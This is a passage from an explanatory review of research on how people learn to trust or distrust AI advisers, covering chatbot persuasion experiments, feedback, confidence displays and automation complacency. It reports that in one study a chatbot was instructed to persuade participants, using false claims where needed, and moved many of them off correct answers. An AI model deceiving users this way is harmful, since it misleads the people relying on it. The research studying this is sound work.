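*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question with a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

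The researchers varied the adviser's track record over the first four conversations. It argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Final question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser right 100% of the time | Right 50% | Right 0% |
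|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person unsure | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Person unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Person sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Person sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Person sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answers, and they followed the helpful AI more than the unhelpful one, but they didn't learn as much as they could have. After four errors in a row, the unhelpful AI still persuaded 61%, on questions where the researchers would have expected about 40% to switch by chance. The students knew something was wrong, since they rated their likelihood of following this AI's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

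In the second experiment, the 128 students received no feedback, and they switched about nine times in ten whether the AI had been right every time or wrong every time.

Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback (the correct answers) or not. It was also a harder test, because the final question was the one each student had answered most confidently and correctly. The AI was always wrong on it, so every student who switched gave up a correct answer. With feedback, the AI that had been right before persuaded 67% of students, and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Four straight errors therefore did not measurably reduce the AI's influence on students who got no feedback, though the wrong AI's ten-point lead could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

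Even successful learning can lead people to wrong answers. These students had correctly learned that the AI was reliable, and 67% of them then gave up a correct answer that they had been 95% sure of. Switching may still have been reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Take a student who expected the AI to be 80% accurate with *S* = 10 and then saw four successes, so that her belief is now 12/14, or 86%. If her confident answers are right only 55% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's, the AI will be right in about 83% of their disagreements and she should switch. If her confident answers were right 95% of the time, she would be right in about 76% of the disagreements and should keep her answer.

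Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and only saw a message that supposedly named the correct answer. Such a message is more like a mark on a mammogram than a five-minute argument is. The messages persuaded far fewer people than conversations did (17% overall, against 42%), but feedback mattered here too. Students who were shown the correct answers as feedback followed a message from a helpful source 25% of the time and from an unhelpful one 6% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

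In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, and compared the AI with human advisers. Everyone got feedback. A better track record made the AI much more persuasive (90% against 55%) but had little effect for human advisers (51% against 45%). In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. In terms of the benchmark, people began with a high *p0*, which left little room for successes to raise it. The researchers conclude that trust in these systems "starts high and is lost rather than gained". This is partly at odds with one of their own comparisons, which included only conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be arguing for a true or a false answer. There, persuasion rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90%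 after a perfect record.

People without feedback noticed some of the AI's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who had resisted the false arguments were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to decide that the AI was unreliable.

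These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether people learn without feedback, but they differ from ordinary use. Each person had five short conversations in one session. The researchers chose questions based on how sure people were of their answers, and they instructed the AI to persuade people as effectively as it could, with false claims if necessary. An AI adviser that errs by accident doesn't usually argue that hard, and it is rarely wrong five times in a row. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and a radiologist who expects to answer for his mistakes might be more suspicious than the participants were. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the older group in the fourth never did the task without feedback.

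### Judging the AI by how often it agrees

Without the correct answers, people can't count the successes and failures that go into the benchmark, but they can still pick up clues. Jones and colleagues cite an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without being told the answers. Someone who doesn't know the exact year of the United States Constitution can still tell that 1450 is far too early, and that an adviser who suggests it is a poor one.

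The most available clue is agreement. A person who thinks he knows the answer will tend to count the AI as right when it agrees with him and wrong when it doesn't. On questions with two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the person with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, the rate of agreement is

*a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h)*

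If a person is right 60% of the time, an AI with 90% accuracy will agree with them on 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% of the questions, and an AI with 60% accuracy will agree on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. The first AI makes a quarter as many errors as the second, but the person sees a difference of only six points in how often each agrees with them. For a person who is right 90% of the time, the two rates are 82% and 58%, a much easier difference to notice. Someone who is only guessing will agree with any AI half the time, so they can't learn how accurate it is from how often they agree.

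| | Agrees with a 90% accurate AI | Agrees with a 60% accurate AI | Cases needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right 60% of the time | 58% | 52% | about 280 |
| Person right 90% of the time | 82% | 58% | about 17 |
| Person sees the correct answers | – | – | about 11 |

The last column gives the number of cases at which the gap between the two rates is twice its typical random error, assuming that the person keeps an exact count and knows his own accuracy. If he overrates himself, he will misjudge the AI. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time but believes he is right 90% of the time will see an excellent AI agree with him on 58% of the questions. He would expect that rate from an AI with 60% accuracy, so he will take the excellent AI for a poor one.

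Agreement can also overstate the software's accuracy. If the radiologist and the software both miss faint cancers, they will agree on those images, and he will count each shared miss as a success for the software. He will also overestimate its accuracy if he looks at its answer first and moves towards it, because he is then partly comparing the software with itself. This is another reason for him to record his own judgement before he sees the advice.

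Jones and colleagues designed their study so that participants could not judge the AI's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. In the first four conversations, the AI agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, whatever its accuracy, and the participant had been right on exactly two of the questions. In ordinary use, agreement is usually some indication of accuracy, so people without feedback may judge the AI somewhat better than these students did. How much better depends on how good they are at the task.

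In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 participants still had a poor idea of an AI's accuracy after judging 160 photographs of faces over about 40 minutes. For each face, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. They weren't told the correct answers between rounds. Their initial answers were right 61.8% of the time, and the AI was right 76.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, their initial answers would have agreed with it on only about 56% of the faces.

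Afterwards, participants who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated it at 67.0% on average, and the typical estimate was off by 18.4 points. Kovach and colleagues had told another group that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and had shown them its success rates again in every round. That group's average estimate was hardly better, at 68.2%, though individual estimates were closer, with a typical error of 13.8 points. This information made little difference to how far people moved towards the AI's advice. Across both groups, participants' final answers were right 66.2% of the time, ten points less than if they had copied the AI, and the researchers found no clear improvement over the rounds.

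### Learning the outcome of only some decisions

Many people get feedback on only some of their decisions. A radiologist, for example, hears about the patients he calls back for more tests but not about those he sends home. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models what someone in this position will come to believe about a machine over a very long run of cases.

In the model, a doctor decides whether to order biopsies, using her own judgement and a machine's recommendation. The machine is either better than she is or worse, and she doesn't know which. She learns whether a patient has the disease only if she orders the biopsy, so she updates her belief about the machine only on those patients. She follows the machine if she strongly believes it is better, and her own judgement if she strongly doubts it. In between, she weighs the two and may, for example, order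 a biopsy only when both point to disease.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. A better machine correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, and a worse machine 80% of each. The doctor has the better machine and follows it. It recommends biopsies for 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, and correctly clears 810 others. She sees 90 successes and 90 false alarms. She never checks the 810 correct all-clears, so she misses most of the evidence that the machine is accurate.

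By Bayes' rule, a correct alarm is only weak evidence that the machine is "better" rather than "worse", because both kinds catch most disease (the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8). A false alarm is stronger evidence that it is "worse", because worse machines raise false alarms twice as often (0.2 against 0.1). If the doctor sees as many false alarms as correct ones, her belief in the machine falls even though it is good. Eventually she returns to her own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine would have cleared. Many of them turn out to be healthy, which restores her belief in the machine. She starts to follow it again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

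De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the outcome depends on how common the disease is. If the machine is better, the doctor wavers forever when the disease is rarer than some threshold, and learns the truth when it is more common. If the machine is worse, she learns the truth up to a second, higher threshold. Above that, she may settle permanently on the wrong answer, because she sees many correct alarms and, as long as she follows the machine, never discovers the sick patients it clears. Whether this happens depends partly on luck in the early cases. With the accuracies in the example, the thresholds are about 40% and 60%.

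Cancer is rare in screening, so under the model a radiologist might never come to trust a good system. A specialist whose patients are mostly ill might instead keep trusting a bad one. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, concludes that people may keep overruling a good algorithm because their work prevents them from finding out that it is good, not because they are averse to algorithms.

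The result depends heavily on the assumption that the doctor ignores every case she doesn't check. In the example, half of the better machine's alarms are right, compared with 80 out of 260 (31%) for the worse one. A doctor who knew to expect those shares could tell from the alarms alone which machine she had. The paper's proofs are about an imagined decision-maker, so experiments would have to test whether real doctors reason this way or make the mistake in the model. The paper does show that even endless feedback may not be enough if it comes from a one-sided selection of cases.

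### Feedback as a remedy

The simplest remedy is to tell people the correct answers. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues is good evidence that this works, at least within a session. On questions that students had answered correctly, feedback cut the influence of a consistently wrong AI from 48% to 21%. A hospital can do something similar by sending every biopsy result to the radiologist who ordered the recall, along with the software's recommendation.

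That still leaves out the patients nobody recalled. To learn about them, the hospital could take a random sample of the images the software left unmarked, have other radiologists reread them, and follow up those patients. The sample has to be random, because otherwise doubtful cases will dominate it and the software will look worse than it is.

The number of cases a person needs to check depends on how small a difference in accuracy matters. About 11 are enough to tell an AI with 90% accuracy from one with 60%, but it takes about 200 to tell 90% from 85%. Few people will keep an accurate count of 200 outcomes in their heads. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the software keep count and display a running total, such as eight correct out of the last ten. Since single outcomes often left people's reports unchanged, a total might change them more, but the researchers haven't tested this. The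 photograph experiment gives some reason for doubt, because people saw accurate figures in every round and made little use of them.

People will never get prompt feedback on many kinds of advice. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they can't spot the errors themselves. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application may be rejected for reasons unrelated to the AI's help in writing it, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

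Even prompt and complete feedback mainly teaches people how accurate the AI is on average. The students who gave up a correct answer after four good experiences had learned that average well, but they couldn't use it to recognize that the fifth answer was wrong. To judge when an error is likely, the radiologist needs to know which kinds of image the software gets wrong. If it is right on 95% of ordinary images but only 60% of those with dense tissue, he should rely on it for the ordinary images and look harder at the dense ones. He can learn this only by tracking its accuracy separately for each kind, and if one image in ten shows dense tissue, he has to check about 110 images to see 11 of them.

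## How the timing and type of errors affect later trust

Suppose two radiologists each see the software get eight images right and two wrong. The first sees both errors at the start, and the second sees them at the end. If the software's accuracy is constant, both should end with the same estimate of it under Bayes' rule. With the earlier prior of 80%, held as firmly as if it rested on ten cases, the first radiologist's estimate drops to 67% after the errors and then climbs back to 80%. The second's rises to 89% and then falls to 80%.

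The timing of errors may affect how much people trust the software later. Early errors might do more damage because a bad first impression affects how people interpret later evidence, an effect known as primacy. People might instead give too much weight to whatever happened last, known as recency, which would make late errors worse. Biswas and colleagues cite research that found both effects. Giving late errors more weight could also be reasonable. A radiologist who sees two failures after a run of successes may suspect that an update has changed the software, in which case the earlier successes are no longer good evidence of how it performs. To separate this suspicion from recency, researchers could truthfully tell people that the software has not changed and test whether late errors still affect trust more than early ones.

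### Errors at the start or end of a session

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that an image classifier had supposedly chosen. Some participants saw the 19 correct names first, and the others saw the 21 wrong names first. About half the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest were mostly computing students who knew little about insects. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five images during a session of roughly 20 minutes.

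Entomologists who saw the errors first reported less trust on average than those who saw them last, but an ideal learner would show the same difference. With the radiologist's prior, a learner who saw the 19 right names first would reach a belief of 93% before the errors began, while one who saw the 21 wrong names first would fall to 26%. Both would finish at 54%, but their average beliefs over the session would differ widely.

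The participants' estimates of the system's accuracy, made after the last image, are a better test. Everyone saw the same 40 images, but entomologists who saw the errors first gave lower estimates than those who saw them last. This is evidence that first impressions affected the estimates. If recent answers had mattered more, or if participants had suspected that the system had changed, those who saw the errors first should have given higher estimates, because they had just seen 19 correct answers in a row.

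Only eight of the 27 entomologists in that group said their trust had risen slightly, and five thought it had fallen, even though the system had improved. One wrote, "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response." Nobody told participants which names were right, so they had to judge for themselves. Someone who had already stopped trusting the system might have looked less carefully at the later images, or doubted names that were correct. If so, the bad start distorted how they judged new evidence, not just how much weight they gave to old evidence.

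The participants rated their trust but made no decisions, so the study doesn't show whether the order of errors changed reliance. Low trust would probably have helped them with a system that was wrong more than half the time. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) studied how trust develops over multiple interactions with a system. They also found that first impressions mattered, but so did later improvements in accuracy, which suggests that trust can recover from a bad start.

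### Algorithm aversion after a visible error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) is the best-known work on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. Nourani and colleagues summarise it as showing that people who had seen an algorithm err tended to avoid it and favour a human. Biswas and colleagues cite it as evidence that a few visible errors can lower trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, and can discourage people from using an algorithm that is better than the alternative.

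Losing some trust after an error is normal learning. It becomes aversion when a person switches to a less accurate adviser or to their own less accurate judgement. Suppose a radiologist is right on 75% of images and believes, correctly, that the software is right on 85%. If he gives that belief the weight of ten observed cases, one error should lower his estimate to about 77%, still above his own 75%. If he stops using the software and relies on himself, he will make 25 errors per hundred images instead of the software's 15.

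Experience with a good AI can increase reliance, at least when people learn the correct answers. In the first chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI that was always right persuaded 80% of students who disagreed with it during the first conversation and 95% during the fourth. For the AI that was right half the time, the share fell from 77% to 54%. But these students showed little aversion to AI at the start, so the experiment doesn't show that experience can overcome it.

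Lee, Woo and colleagues ran two longer experiments for *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* In these, 122 and 135 business students in South Korea rated the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a 20-point scale, in three sessions over about two months. They made an estimate, saw the AI's rating, and chose whether to accept it and change their estimate. In the second experiment, they also had each company's rating from the year before. Participants accepted the AI's advice in about a third of all cases.

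After the researchers allowed for differences between the three sessions, participants' willingness to accept advice fell by roughly half a percentage point with each further company, so the results don't show a steady decline in aversion. In the first experiment, as participants gained experience, their own initial estimates moved closer to the AI's, and those who accepted advice moved slightly further towards it. In the second, their initial estimates moved further from the AI's, possibly because they relied on last year's rating instead, and those who accepted advice moved less far towards it.

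Participants saw only their overall performance at the end of each session, so they never saw the AI misjudge a particular company. The experiments therefore test repeated use more than how trust recovers after a visible error. Participants who moved further towards the AI's rating tended to be more accurate, so caution about the AI's ratings probably made decisions worse.

Giving people some control over an algorithm may make them more willing to use it than experience alone would. Lee and colleagues cite a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

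### Confident errors and hedged errors

Many AI systems display a confidence level with each answer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned the truth and won or lost the amount they had bet. The questions had made-up premises, so participants couldn't already know the answers or look them up. Sessions lasted just under seven minutes on average.

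On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide, ranging from 45% to 85% on right answers and from 20% to 55% on wrong ones. Someone who used this information perfectly would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly, and people who saw only ordinary questions judged 89% correctly. They also bet more as the session went on, although about 18 of the 60 answers they saw were wrong. Errors seem to do little damage to trust when the AI reports low confidence in those answers.

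Confident errors had a much larger effect. In another group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly, each with at least 70% confidence, and then went back to normal. These people's bets dropped by 1.4 cents. They won 4.0 cents per question afterwards, compared with 5.2 cents for people who saw only ordinary questions.

Another group saw the AI give five *right* answers in a row with a stated confidence of only 10% to 40%. Their bets fell less, but they also won only 4.2 cents per question afterwards. An AI can therefore lose trust without making an error if it reports low confidence in answers that turn out to be right.

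Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
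| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop after a single error was small enough to be chance. After five errors, people were still betting less in the last 20 questions, although they had again become almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who had seen no confident errors. A correct bet won as much as an incorrect one lost, so anyone who was right 90% of the time would maximise their expected winnings by betting the full 10 cents. People bet too little by this standard even without confident errors, and the errors made them bet even less. After nine errors, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones suffered as well.

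Some of this caution was reasonable. On ordinary questions, the AI was always right when its confidence was 70% or more, but people who had just seen five confident errors couldn't know that. Over the whole session, they would have seen about 14 confident answers turn out right and five turn out wrong, so someone who gave them equal weight would expect a confident answer to be right about three times in four. To judge later answers more accurately, they would have had to realise that the AI had failed for one short stretch and then returned to normal. Because the AI's reliability changed, the experiment doesn't cleanly test the effect of order, and the lower bets don't prove that people's distrust was irrational.

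The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. A participant who was sure an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents against it, so the bets reflect participants' confidence in their own judgment of the AI as much as their trust in it.

### Errors that people don't notice

An error can lower trust only if someone notices it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 American adults planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and could use a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers had removed a key step from each of the chatbot's plans. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Their confidence in the AI still rose. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice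 or not, and those who received it became more confident both in the AI and in themselves.

In this case trust rose even though the decisions had a serious flaw, because the plans read well and nothing drew attention to what was missing. A plausible error of commission can be equally hard to spot. In the final conversation of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, on questions where the students were unsure, the chatbot persuaded 82% of them when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one. That difference could easily be due to chance.

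Whether an error is obvious depends partly on how hard the case is for the person. The insect experiment provides indirect evidence of this. Entomologists could recognise many of the wrong names, and the order of the errors affected their trust. Novices saw the same names, but the order had no significant effect on their trust, and they greatly overestimated the system's accuracy. The novices were computing students, who may also think more highly of image classifiers than entomologists do, so the comparison is imperfect.

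Errors on easy cases could lead people to reject good advice on hard ones. One entomologist called an AI system's mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. It would be sensible to expect a junior colleague who made such mistakes to do even worse on hard cases, but an AI may not, because different cases may be hard for it. Software that mistakes an ordinary fold of skin for a tumour may still be good at finding faint cancers. A radiologist who stops using it after seeing the mistake would lose its help on the cases where he needs it most. Nourani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had seen a system give poorly justified predictions tended to disagree with it even when it was right.

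On hard cases the danger is the opposite, that the radiologist will rely on the software too much. If he and the software both miss a faint cancer, he sees no error and so has no reason to rely on the software less.

### Systematic errors and carry-over between tasks

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, let people distrust the AI only in the cases where it fails, such as images of dense tissue. However, people may also start making the same errors themselves.

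Dhuliawala and colleagues tested how well people limit their distrust to the type of question an AI gets wrong. They labelled each question as trivia or mathematics and gave confident wrong answers to only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so people noticed the pattern, but more than half of the drop carried over to questions on which the AI was as reliable as before. Some carry-over makes sense, because a system that gets sums confidently wrong may have other faults, but here it made people too cautious with good answers.

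Beliefs about an AI's accuracy can also carry over to a later task. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people used the same AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than others' at the end of one task expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next.

This correlation may arise partly because some people give high ratings to everything, though the analysis allowed for stable differences between participants. The AI's actual accuracy provides better evidence because the researchers varied the order of the tasks. When they left people's reported beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's accuracy in one task predicted what people expected of it in the next.

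Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as a departure from rationality. That seems too strict when one AI does all three tasks, because how well a system writes may be evidence of how well it plans. But the AI in this experiment was far more accurate on the picture questions than on grammar. Trust carried over from pictures to grammar would encourage people to accept wrong advice, and distrust carried over from grammar to pictures would discourage them from accepting right advice.

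A failure by one system can reduce the use of others. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others on a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. They also cite Manoli and others, who found that after an AI behaved harmfully, people became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and that this spread of distrust was weaker toward people in general when a human behaved the same way. Such distrust is harder to justify than distrust of the same AI in a new task, unless the systems share a developer or training data. If a hospital replaces a bad system with a good one, its radiologists may reject the new system's advice because of the old one's mistakes.

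### Remedies

Telling people how accurate the AI is before they start should make a single early error lower their trust less. If the radiologist's 80% estimate comes from a trustworthy test of 100 cases, the first error he sees should lower it only to 79%. But if the software is right on only 60% of his own images, his estimate would still be 74% after 40 cases.

People don't always use such figures, as the photograph experiment showed. It may help more to explain what kinds of error to expect. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and others in which information about a system's limitations and errors helped people avoid both relying on it too much and abandoning it. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, showing new users a mix of right and wrong answers so that they don't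 form their first impression from an unlucky run.

General warnings that AI can be wrong seem to have little effect. Colombatto and colleagues told participants that AI systems "can make mistakes" and repeated the warning beside the button for requesting advice. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Many participants in both studies still accepted faulty advice. Neither study had a comparison group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped a little, but they didn't identify which answers to doubt.

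An AI can provide that clue by expressing more uncertainty about answers that are more likely to be wrong. The betting experiment is good evidence that this works when the displayed confidence is accurate, since people used it to judge about nine answers in ten correctly. It's also evidence against making an AI sound doubtful about everything, because people who saw five hedged right answers went on to win less. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that expected calibration error, the standard measure of whether an AI's confidence matches its accuracy, ignores the greater harm that confident errors do to trust. A developer who wants people to keep using good advice should therefore take particular care to prevent confident errors.

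An AI system could also adapt to the user's current level of trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried to predict people's bets from their behaviour. A model that used only the AI's displayed confidence was off by 2.9 cents on average, and the best model that also used each person's history was off by 1.8 cents. The researchers suggest that a system could use such predictions to try to raise low trust.

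*Adjust for Trust* (2025) predicts that people accept more wrong advice when their trust is high and reject more right advice when it is low. If so, a system that only tried to raise trust would lead people to accept more right advice but also more wrong advice. It would also need to encourage people to check its advice when their trust is too high.

Admitting and correcting an error may restore some trust. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which trust fell sharply after a conspicuous error and partly recovered after later corrections. Their own experiment had 157 participants, who each planned a course schedule with a human adviser in a single simulated session. In some versions the adviser made a mistake, which an AI assistant or the adviser then corrected, so every participant got a valid schedule. People who had seen a mistake still trusted the adviser less and were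 less willing to use that adviser again, and they didn't trust the AI more when it had caught the mistake.

That experiment concerns an AI that corrects a person, so it is only indirect evidence about an AI that corrects itself. It suggests that fixing a mistake doesn't undo the loss of trust in whoever made it. A correction can still improve later decisions. If the software's maker tells the radiologist that last month's marks on dense tissue were unreliable, he learns of errors he might never have discovered and can check such marks more carefully. His trust in the software may fall as a result, which is appropriate for images of dense tissue.

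## Why people check less when AI errors are rare

A radiologist who uses AI software has to decide for each image whether to check the software's answer. Checking takes time, and when errors are rare, most checks find nothing. If he checks less as the software improves, he may be making a sensible choice, or his attention may be slipping.

### Checking as a choice

Let *e* be the error rate that a person believes the AI has, *d* the chance that a check finds an error when there is one, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *m* the cost of a check. On average a check saves *e·d·L*, so it is worth making when

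*e·d·L > m*

Suppose that *d* = 0.6, and that *L* = 100 and *m* = 2 in a unit that covers both harm to patients and the radiologist's time. If the software is wrong on 5% of images, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3. This exceeds *m*, so the radiologist checks every image. He catches 60% of the errors, and 2% of all cases end in an uncaught error.

Then an update cuts the software's error rate to 3%. A check now saves only 1.8, so he stops checking, and the share of cases that end in an uncaught error rises from 2% to 3%. In the joint accuracy identity, *a* rises from 0.95 to 0.97 and *k* falls from 0.6 to 0. If he accepts all correct advice, *Q* falls from 0.98 to 0.97.

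He was still right to stop checking. Before the update, the average loss per case was 4, with 2 from the check and 2 from uncaught errors. Afterwards it was 3, and it would have been 3.2 if he had kept checking. A hospital that counted only wrong decisions would see decision quality fall and might blame complacency, although patients and staff together were better off.

### When less checking does harm

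With these numbers, the radiologist should stop checking once the error rate falls to 3.33%. He will stop too early if he believes the rate is lower than it is, which can happen even if he keeps a careful count. Suppose the software is wrong on 5% of images, and he catches 60% of the errors and never learns of the rest. He then sees errors on 3% of images. If he takes that for the true rate, he stops checking, and the cost per case rises from 4 to 5. From then on he finds no errors, so his estimate keeps falling unless someone tells him the outcomes.

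People who overrate their own checking are more likely to make this mistake. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people solving problems with AI over three waves, reports a gap of 32.2 percentage points between participants' confidence in their checking and their competence at it. The gap persisted in every wave. The paper warns of a loop in which confident users rely on the AI more and check it less. That is plausible, but overconfidence could also lead to more checking, since a person who overrates *d* has more reason to make each check. They would then be too sure that whatever passed the check is correct.

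Less checking also does harm when someone else bears the loss. If a radiologist counts only half of the loss from a missed cancer, he acts as if *L* were 50. At a 5% error rate, a check is then worth only 1.5 to him, so he skips it, even though it is worth 3 when the patient's full loss is counted.

Errors may also cluster in serious cases. Suppose the software tends to fail on aggressive cancers, so that an error does 300 units of harm on the images it gets wrong but would do only 100 on an average image. Even at a 3% error rate, a check then prevents 5.4 units of harm on average rather than 1.8.

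### The first complacency experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some people the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating system.

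This is weaker evidence about rare errors than it may seem, because the study compared constant with changing reliability, and some constant systems missed many malfunctions. Alternating reliability may have kept people alert by repeatedly giving them a reason to reassess the system.

When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. We would expect this from the checking rule, because people who also have to steer give up more by watching the gauges. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found overreliance in single tasks too, and tied it more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks. According to that review, people also trust a system too much when its output is harder to verify.

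Later experiments studied advice rather than monitoring. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis from an automated aid and recorded how many of them participants opened. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during training tended to check less.

### The first failure and "looking but not seeing"

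*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named its cause. Students could check the diagnosis by opening two to four readings, and for the hardest faults they also had to intervene in the system.

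In the first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned students that it was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong one. Of the 14 without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Yet the students had hardly cut back on checking. They opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, with no significant decline over the two hours. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort. They also checked a little less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex.

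Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it went through them at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. In the checking rule, these students still incurred *m*, but their *d* had fallen sharply. A hospital that logs how often radiologists open an image could therefore wrongly conclude that they check carefully.

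The second experiment, with 88 students, varied how many correct diagnoses came before a final wrong one and whether the session also began with a wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Accepted the final error, no earlier error | Accepted the final error, one earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single earlier failure cut the share of students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference, and among students who had seen no failure, fewer accepted the error after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. This counts against the idea that complacency grows with every success. But with 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The aid had also never failed during practice, so even the shorter run followed a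 perfect record.

Some students again checked the readings without taking them in. Of the 11 who accepted the final error, five had opened every reading needed to check the diagnosis, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower.

The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Students who had seen it regained their initial trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses. But they kept opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure, and the difference lasted throughout the two-hour session.

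An ideal learner might do the same. Suppose a student expects the aid to be wrong 5% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen one error in 20 cases, and her *d*, *L* and *m* match the radiologist's. After ten correct diagnoses in a row, her estimate drops to 3.33%, and she stops checking. If instead the first diagnosis is wrong, her estimate rises to 9.5%, and it takes 39 correct diagnoses to bring it down to 3.33%. After 20 of those, she should still be checking, even if she no longer feels distrustful.

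### Rare targets in visual search

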